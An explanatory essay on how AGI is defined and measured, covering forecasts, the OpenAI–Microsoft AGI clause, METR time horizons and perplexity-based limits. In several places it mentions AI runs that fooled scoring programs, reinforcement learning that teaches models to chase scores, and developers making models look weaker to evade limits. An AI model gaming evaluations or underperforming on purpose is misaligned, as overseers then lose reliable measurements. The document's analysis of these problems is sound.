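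The median forecast has moved a long way. The Decoder reports that it was about 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and about a year later January 2026. January 2026 passed without the event occurring. The Metaculus median was October 17, 2027 in late October 2025 and June 23, 2028 by June 2026. Both forecasts put the event about two years away, so it was expected no sooner after eight months of rapid progress in AI. In July the median moved earlier, to September 3, 2027, and the question was still open.

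Forecasters a few years ago may have overestimated how well a chatbot would perform under questioning. But the tests have not become harder, and AI has become much better at everything they were meant to measure. Part of the remaining wait must be for somebody to run the tests properly and somebody else to judge the results.

Delays of this kind can distort other forecasts. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median forecast is 28.1. If weak AGI is officially dated a year late because nobody tested a system on an Atari game, the measured gap will be a year shorter, and AI progress will seem faster than it was.

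### A contract that ended at AGI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, in return for rights to license its "pre-AGI" technology. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) followed the wording of this arrangement through seven years of announcements.

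OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Howard's clairvoyant would have to ask which humans, and whether "most" means most hours or most wages. The definition also has the flaw Newman saw in counting open problem reports. Once an AI does a job cheaply, people stop paying much for it, so AI could keep taking over jobs without ever doing most of the valuable work. Karnofsky avoided this problem by referring to the jobs of 2016.

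In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete criterion in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

The reported test is hard to check despite its dollar figure, because it required the *ability* to generate the profits, and accountants can only count profits a company has made. The figure also has little to do with generality. A company could earn $100 billion from one very good advertising tool, while a system that could do any job might earn almost nothing if competitors offered the same thing at cost.

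The threshold makes more sense as a way of protecting Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reports that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from the claims of Microsoft, its largest partner. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and wanted to delay that declaration for as long as possible. The profit test prevented OpenAI from making it until its systems could earn enough to pay its investors in full. OpenAI also had its own reason to hold back, because it relied on Microsoft's money and a disputed declaration would probably have ended in court.

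In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. They also made less depend on that declaration. Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's models through 2032, even if they reached AGI. Its exclusive rights would still end at AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would therefore still lose some rights if the panel confirmed AGI, but as a large shareholder it would also gain from anything that made OpenAI more valuable. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article published that week, describes Microsoft as a new entrant in the race to AGI.

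The expert panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could reject a premature claim but could do nothing if OpenAI waited too long to make one. The definition was also vague enough that even experts with no stake in the outcome might have disagreed about what "most economically valuable work" meant.

In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. On April 27 they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032. This left the panel with nothing to decide, and Willison took it to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The companies had billions of dollars at stake and every reason to find a workable definition of AGI, but they settled on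 calendar dates and a cap.

### Declaring AGI when nothing depends on it

On September 3, 2026, about four months after the clause ended, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

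OpenAI's incentives had changed again. Until that April, a declaration would have gone to a panel and affected Microsoft's rights. Now it no longer had those consequences, and it helped to launch a product. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, which sells the chips that AI companies use, also announced that AGI had arrived. As the AGI Society points out, neither of them gave a definition or a test. Even to resolve a forecast about whether OpenAI will *claim* to have AGI, someone would have to decide whether its president's personal belief counts.

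*OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* compares Astra's launch with OpenAI's charter. OpenAI published Astra's scores in mathematics, puzzles and hacking, but not on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. GDPval is the closest thing OpenAI has to a measurement of what the charter describes, but a high score would not have proved that Astra fit that description, because GDPval consists of one-off tasks and most jobs involve months of connected work. The missing score also doesn't show that Astra would have done badly.

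The AGI Society reviewed the proposed tests for AGI and concluded that none is generally accepted. Scores can depend heavily on how a model is run. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The test's creators warn that even a near-perfect score shouldn't count as proof of AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, proposed ten very different tasks and would accept eight successes as strong evidence of generality.

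The AGI Society also asks which system has an ability. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. An observer could easily credit both achievements to "OpenAI's AI". The Metaculus question's single-system requirement was meant to prevent this confusion.

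### Breadth and skill as separate scales

A yes-or-no definition of AGI combines how many things a system can do with how well it does them. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind separated the two in a framework called Levels of AGI. It classes systems as narrow or general and grades their performance against people's. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A top chess program is superhuman but narrow. The researchers classed the 2023 version of ChatGPT as general but only emerging.

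The grid lets two people agree that a system is general while disagreeing about its level, which is better than arguing over a single word. But someone must still list the tasks and choose a rule for combining the results. Suppose a system beats every human at six tasks out of ten and does no better than an unskilled person at the other four. It is at least competent if the rule is "most tasks", but only emerging if the rule is "all tasks". AI's abilities are uneven enough for that choice to shift the date a level is reached by years.

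### Naming the change and its trigger

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, sees this unevenness as the reason to stop using the term. Toner compares AGI to a cloud. From a distance it was a useful thing to point at, because every AI of the early 2000s was narrow and fell short of any definition. The best systems of 2026 are inside the cloud. They have passed some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so one person can say that AGI has arrived while another says that it is ten years off, and both can be right by their own definitions. (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and argue that AGI is not a milestone at all.)

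Toner thinks people who say "once we have AGI, everything will change" should name the change they expect and what would trigger it. Toner gives several examples. AI that fully automates AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving AI in a runaway process. AI as adaptable as a human worker could cause massive, permanent job losses. AI that no longer needed people to supply its energy and chips could operate without them. And if AI became conscious, people would have to treat it differently.

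None of these triggers would pass the clarity test as it stands, since "as adaptable as humans" is about as vague as "generally intelligent". The advice still helps because it separates the claim about capability from the claim about its effects. Someone who predicts mass unemployment from adaptable AI could be wrong about when such AI will arrive, or right about that and wrong about the unemployment. If "AGI" is the only milestone, a forecaster can't distinguish these errors. Naming the trigger also helps a forecaster choose which evidence to collect, because a test of research skill has little bearing on whether AI could run a power station.

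Toner also suggests describing vivid outcomes, such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. Such an outcome would be easy to recognise but would come far too late to serve as a warning, so it suits a discussion of where AI might lead better than a forecast of its next steps. Ajeya Cotra, whom Toner credits with inspiring the example, has suggested her own replacements for the term.

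### Precision against relevance

The philosopher Toby Ord and a commenter disagreed about how exact AI milestones need to be, in a 2026 exchange under Ord's essay on broad timelines for AI. Ord likens AGI to a cloud and thinks the concept becomes less useful as we approach it. The threshold he cares about is AI capable enough to dramatically change civilisation. He gave three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

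The commenter replied that these three milestones were at least as vague as AGI. People would argue for years about whether an AI *could* take over, just as they have argued about whether AGI is here. Nobody had explained how to tell permanently unemployable people from unemployed ones. The three events also differ a good deal, which makes the vagueness worse. If Ord wanted measurable and uncontroversial milestones, the commenter said, these would prove unsuitable as they drew near, as AGI had.

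Ord accepted that the examples were vague and might not occur together, but knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know how long people have left to influence how AI turns out, such as the deadline for solving alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). A checkable substitute would be the year when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, but a forecaster would then also have to forecast how that year relates to the deadline. The year might also depend on jobs in the last 1% that have no bearing on whether AI could take over, such as those that people reserve for humans because someone must be legally responsible or because the client wants a personal relationship.

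The commenter is right that Ord's threshold can't settle a disagreement. Two people who both say "2035" may mean events years apart, and if 2035 passes without a takeover, each can claim that AI could have taken over but didn't. Unemployability has a similar flaw, because a clairvoyant could see whether people ever worked again but not whether they could have. Everyone else would have to wait decades just to learn whether people worked again.

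Ord is also right that a planner needs the deadline, and that an event doesn't become the deadline by being easy to measure. The complaint about the last 1% is weaker because it depends on the 99% threshold. A question about 80% of remote jobs would mostly avoid it. The question could also be about whether AI can do the work, regardless of what the law allows, just as Yudkowsky and Christiano dropped the open-source rule from their bet. That would remove the problem of legal responsibility, but not the problem of clients who are paying for human company.

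Ord still needs to forecast how AI capability relates to the deadline, even if he declines to name a checkable event. Anyone who revises a deadline in response to news about AI is already assuming some connection between the two, and writing it down lets others criticise it. Suppose a planner expects AI to be able to do 80% of remote jobs in 2034 and thinks it could seize control two years earlier, which makes the deadline 2032. If AI's progress on remote jobs is well behind schedule in 2029, the planner has a reason to push the deadline back. A critic who still thinks 2032 is right would have to explain why AI could seize control so long before it could do most remote jobs.

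## Task length as a scale: METR's time horizon

To check in 2029 whether AI is on schedule, a planner needs a measure of intermediate progress. The best-known is the time horizon, which rates an AI by the length of the tasks it can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which METR predicts the AI will succeed at a set rate, usually 50%.

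METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls the result the most famous chart in AI. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say it helped start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include US senator Bernie Sanders.

### From tasks to hours

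METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. Each task must also be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

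METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR's staff use a small practice set to choose the AI's tools and settings, then run the AI six times on each test task. They look for runs in which the AI fooled the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them. All this usually takes at least one to two weeks.

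Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve gives the AI's chance of success, *p*, on a task of length *t*:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. The slope *b* is the amount by which the logarithm of the odds of success falls each time the task doubles in length. (METR uses natural logarithms throughout, which changes the size of *b* but not the horizon.)

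An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the 50% horizon by 1.39/*b* doublings:

$$h_{80} = h \times 2^{-1.39/b}$$

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives about 2.3 doublings, and halving 16 hours 2.3 times gives an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. The AI would have a 65% chance of completing an 8-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a 32-hour one.

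The 50% and 80% horizons can give different impressions of the same model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'.

A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

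### A horizon of one work week

A forecaster can turn the scale into a capability milestone by choosing a point on it, such as a 50% horizon of one 40-hour work week. Although the milestone would mean less than it seems to, Howard's clairvoyant could check whether it had been reached by looking up METR's figure, if METR had published one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. The 40 hours are the time a person would need, and an AI that succeeds is typically several times faster. That person is new to the project, like a recent hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the code might need much less time. Nearly all the tasks involve software, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by factors of ten or more. The tasks can also all be scored automatically, while most jobs involve dealing with other people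 and producing results that no program can score. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when the work was scored as a whole.

Few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes, and none requires working with anyone else. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes from such limits that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers.

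These are good reasons not to treat a time horizon as a measure of transformative impact, but weaker reasons to reject it as a measure of capability at software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian compared 26 AI systems on METR's tasks and found that the time a person needs for a task is, overall, a good guide to how hard it is for AI.

### How the scale ran out

METR can measure an AI's horizon only if some of the tasks are too hard for it. If the AI succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the length of the longest ones, where there are few results to constrain it. A handful of successes or failures can then move the crossing point by many hours.

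METR's first set had 170 tasks, of which 14 would take a person eight hours or more. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, had 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The next month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new version as nearly saturated.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that February, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, twice the estimate for the previous leader, which had been released two months earlier. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the results, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical accident.

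In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes widespread alarm on Twitter at the model's reading of about 16 hours. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied that the test had reached its limit only at a 50% success rate, which is a low bar, and could still measure well beyond current results at 80%.

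Marcus was right that METR's tasks leave room to measure success rates above 50%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Mythos at four hours, well within the range of those tasks, so a milestone set at 80% can stay measurable for longer than one set at 50%. This doesn't work at 99%, because measuring that horizon would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

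Version 1.1 could not properly measure a 50% time horizon of one work week (40 hours). Its tasks took at most 30 hours, so METR could have reported that horizon only by extending the curve past its longest task.

### How the method moves the answer

In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on choices that a reasonable analyst might have made differently. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive case because it was closest to the test's ceiling. Suppose someone had asked whether it had a horizon of eight hours, or one working day:

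| Method | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Eight hours? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method, 50% success | 12 h | Yes |
| The same slope for every AI | about 8 h 20 min | Yes |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | No |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min | No |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min | No |
| Standard method, 80% success | about 1 h 10 min | No |

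Using the same slope for every AI gave the best predictions of results that METR had held back from the fitting, more accurate than those from the standard method.

The adjustment for errors matters because human completion times vary a lot. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the best models' horizons. METR stressed that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

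The standard method can also give a better AI a lower score. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the result fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

Other corrections raise the estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it calculates task lengths, and finds that horizons rise by 28–47%. A consistent error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time of the leading horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

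Even a large error in the horizon moves a forecast date fairly little, because horizons have grown quickly. Under version 1.1, horizons since 2023 had doubled every 131 days. At that rate, an error by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, would shift the date of a milestone by about five months. That could easily change the answer to a question with a deadline next spring, but it would hardly affect a disagreement between 2030 and 2045.

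But equal steps on the scale are not equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that AI has nearly as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones, and that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats every doubling as the same amount of progress will overestimate how much models improved while they were passing through the easy stretch.

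METR's updates also change old results. With version 1.1, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5 would therefore have met a three-hour milestone under version 1.1 but not under the first version. A milestone based on the growth rate would have the same problem, because the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Naming the version doesn't fully solve this. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, and some fell by up to 20% even though the tasks hadn't changed.

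### Training for the test

A developer could also add hours to its model's measured time horizon by training on the topics that METR's tasks cover, without making the model better at software work in general. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the public task descriptions make this easier, as does the small number of tasks in the range that determines a leading model's score.

METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private, and most models get similar 50% horizons with or without the public ones. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40% when METR left out the public tasks. Nearly all of that drop came from five public tasks that involve AI research. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised those five. The model also did well on similar tasks elsewhere, so METR suspects the drop mostly shows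 how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

Comparing results on the private and public tasks is a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic's model had seen the solutions, but it only partly answers the objection about topics. If a company trained its model on similar problems, the model would improve on both sets of tasks, so the comparison would not reveal the training. A better check is to test the model on different work.

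### Longer tasks and real work

On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a newer set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence on whether AI can speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. METR had put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, at about an hour.

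The new set also includes more open-ended work, on which AI did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI can therefore do a week of well-specified software work and still be poor at deciding what work is worth doing.

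AI companies' records of their own work show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. On OpenAI's own research tasks, then, its agents had not quite reached a 50% time horizon of two to four hours.

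Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on the chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The rest is presumably because work at these companies is messier than METR's tasks. The chart may still be right about those tasks, but a forecaster would have to allow for both differences before using it to predict how well AI will do an employee's job.

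METR has also tried a measure that doesn't rely on task length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the experts only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

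This measure has no list of tasks to exhaust, since a stronger AI can always find a larger improvement until no further improvement is possible. It also includes the cost of failed experiments, which a time horizon does not. But METR considers the $2,500 figure very uncertain, and a contest to speed up one program is even narrower than a set of software tasks.

### What the question has to fix

A forecast question about time horizons should specify the task set, the reliability level, and whether later corrections count. The simplest rule is to use METR's first published figure for a model and ignore revisions. The reliability level matters because an AI may pass a threshold at 50% reliability long before it does so at 80%. If the threshold is longer than most tasks in the set, the question should use a higher reliability level or a newer set.

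The writer must also decide how to treat the confidence interval. For Opus 4.6, the interval of 5 to 66 hours included the one-week mark of 40 hours, but the central estimate was far below it. Requiring the whole interval to lie above 40 hours would make it more certain that the AI had the ability, but the date the milestone was met would then depend partly on how many long tasks METR had built. When METR added tasks in version 1.1, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, although the AI was the same.

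The last decision is whose models count. METR publishes horizons only for public models, and it doesn't measure all of those. Its list of recent models without a horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the first AI to pass a threshold may never receive a score. Unreleased models are even harder to measure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that outside testers get access only if company policy allows it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying the pace of progress at Anthropic, and the company redacted the most important evidence from their report.

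METR's published figures are enough to resolve a question about when the public can use such an AI. To resolve a question about when the capability first exists, the resolver needs the right to test unreleased models and publish the results. Without that right, the question can still be about when METR first reports that a public model has passed the threshold, but that report may come months after a company has built a model capable of passing it.

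## Training loss as a shared limit

AI companies routinely measure how well their unreleased models predict text. In OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed these figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that AI companies use the measure to set shared limits on development. This measure doesn't require ever-longer tasks, which METR was running out of. But while it measures prediction exactly, it doesn't specify anything else a model can do.

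### How to score a prediction

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. This stage is pretraining. To test the result, they show the model text that they kept out of training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

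$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

Suppose the test text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average to a loss of 1.39. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower loss means better predictions.

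### What OpenAI saw at each value

OpenAI mainly measures loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki reports "transformative capabilities" in mathematics and cybersecurity at losses below 0.8. The phrase refers to what the models can do, not to a measured change in the economy. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking answers began once it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

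Pachocki expects more such abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Pachocki also stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand that the earlier abilities would appear at the loss values where they did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as responding that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which loss.

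It is hard to see how anyone could have. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. That probability rises to 47% at a loss of 0.76 and to about 50% in the 0.68–0.70 window. The rise from 37% to 47% gives no indication that a model will start to solve open problems in mathematics, nor does the further rise to 50% indicate what comes next.

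OpenAI matched abilities to loss values after the fact, and from only a handful of cases. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but doubts it shows that lower loss caused them, since everything about these models was improving at the same time. The training loss of OpenAI's models also changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable.

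Equal drops in loss may not be equal gains. No model is likely to reach zero loss, because nobody can predict everything people write. The lowest possible loss is unknown, but if it were 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, and an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Pachocki expects that small improvements near the lowest possible loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence.

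The window may be close. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. Another drop of the same size would bring the loss to 0.703.

### The proposed rule

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

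The post doesn't specify the milestone any further, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. If developers chose a limit of 0.70, Howard's clairvoyant could tell whether a model had crossed it, but not whether its developer had been allowed to, because the milestone would still be open to interpretation. A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring could mean any new monitoring program or only one that catches 99% of misbehaviour in an agreed test.

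Pachocki thinks the matter is urgent because research on pretraining could change as suddenly as mathematics did. Deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and AI might start finding them in large numbers as soon as 2027. Those ideas would produce better models, and Pachocki doubts that monitoring would improve fast enough. OpenAI's training loss already fell steeply in 2026, though the company attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

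On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for adjustable limits on superintelligence, defined relative to human abilities. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes perplexity as one part of the common measure they suggest. But a loss of 0.70 doesn't measure how a model compares with people, so somebody would still have to decide how far above human ability that model was.

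Loss has a clear advantage over the measure that some laws already use. California and New York identify the most advanced models partly by whether training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, including some that were the most capable of their time. Better training methods can lower the loss without raising the number of calculations, so a limit on calculations doesn't account for them.

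### Comparing one company with another

A loss figure means little without the test text and the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If the first model's tokenizer divides the passage into 25 tokens and the second's divides it into 20, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, and the second model seems worse. The same problem could affect OpenAI's curve, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this.

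The training losses that Anthropic released in December fall from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased internal model. Fable's loss is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but this is not evidence that Fable is the better model.

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, called this a special case and suggested that companies might report loss per byte of text instead. That would remove the effect of the tokenizer, but companies would still have to agree on a test text.

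### The same loss, very different models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

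Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch publishes its own scores, with ranges of uncertainty, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and they give the same ranking:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
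| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. On Epoch's scale, the step from GPT-4o to o3 was almost twice as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, yet the loss hardly changed. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to about 133 and then 140.5.

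Pachocki had already listed this weakness, noting that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Kaplan's figures show how much loss misses. They are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so the two disagree less than the exchange might suggest.

### Making a model look worse

Companies usually want good scores, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to want a bad one. Kaplan's second objection, as 机器之心 recounts it, is an application of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to aim at it. Developers could raise the reported loss in several ways without weakening the finished model:

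- They could change how quickly they shrink the adjustments to the model near the end of pretraining, which affects its final loss.
- They could add a second training goal, or use a method that doesn't aim at predicting the next token.
- They could let the format of the test text drift away from the format the model trained on.

A company could do this without intending to cheat. It might choose a slightly different training method for several reasons, including that the method keeps the loss above the limit. It would give up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. By contrast, to look weak on a broad set of capability tests, it would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

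The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller, cheaper base model and train it much more on tasks, or move some of the text prediction into the later stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

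Kaplan considers heavy reinforcement learning the riskier route. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with its own way of scoring the model's work. If an environment's scoring is faulty, intense training can teach the model to pursue the score instead of the task. Some of the misbehaviour Anthropic recently reported was connected with faulty environments.

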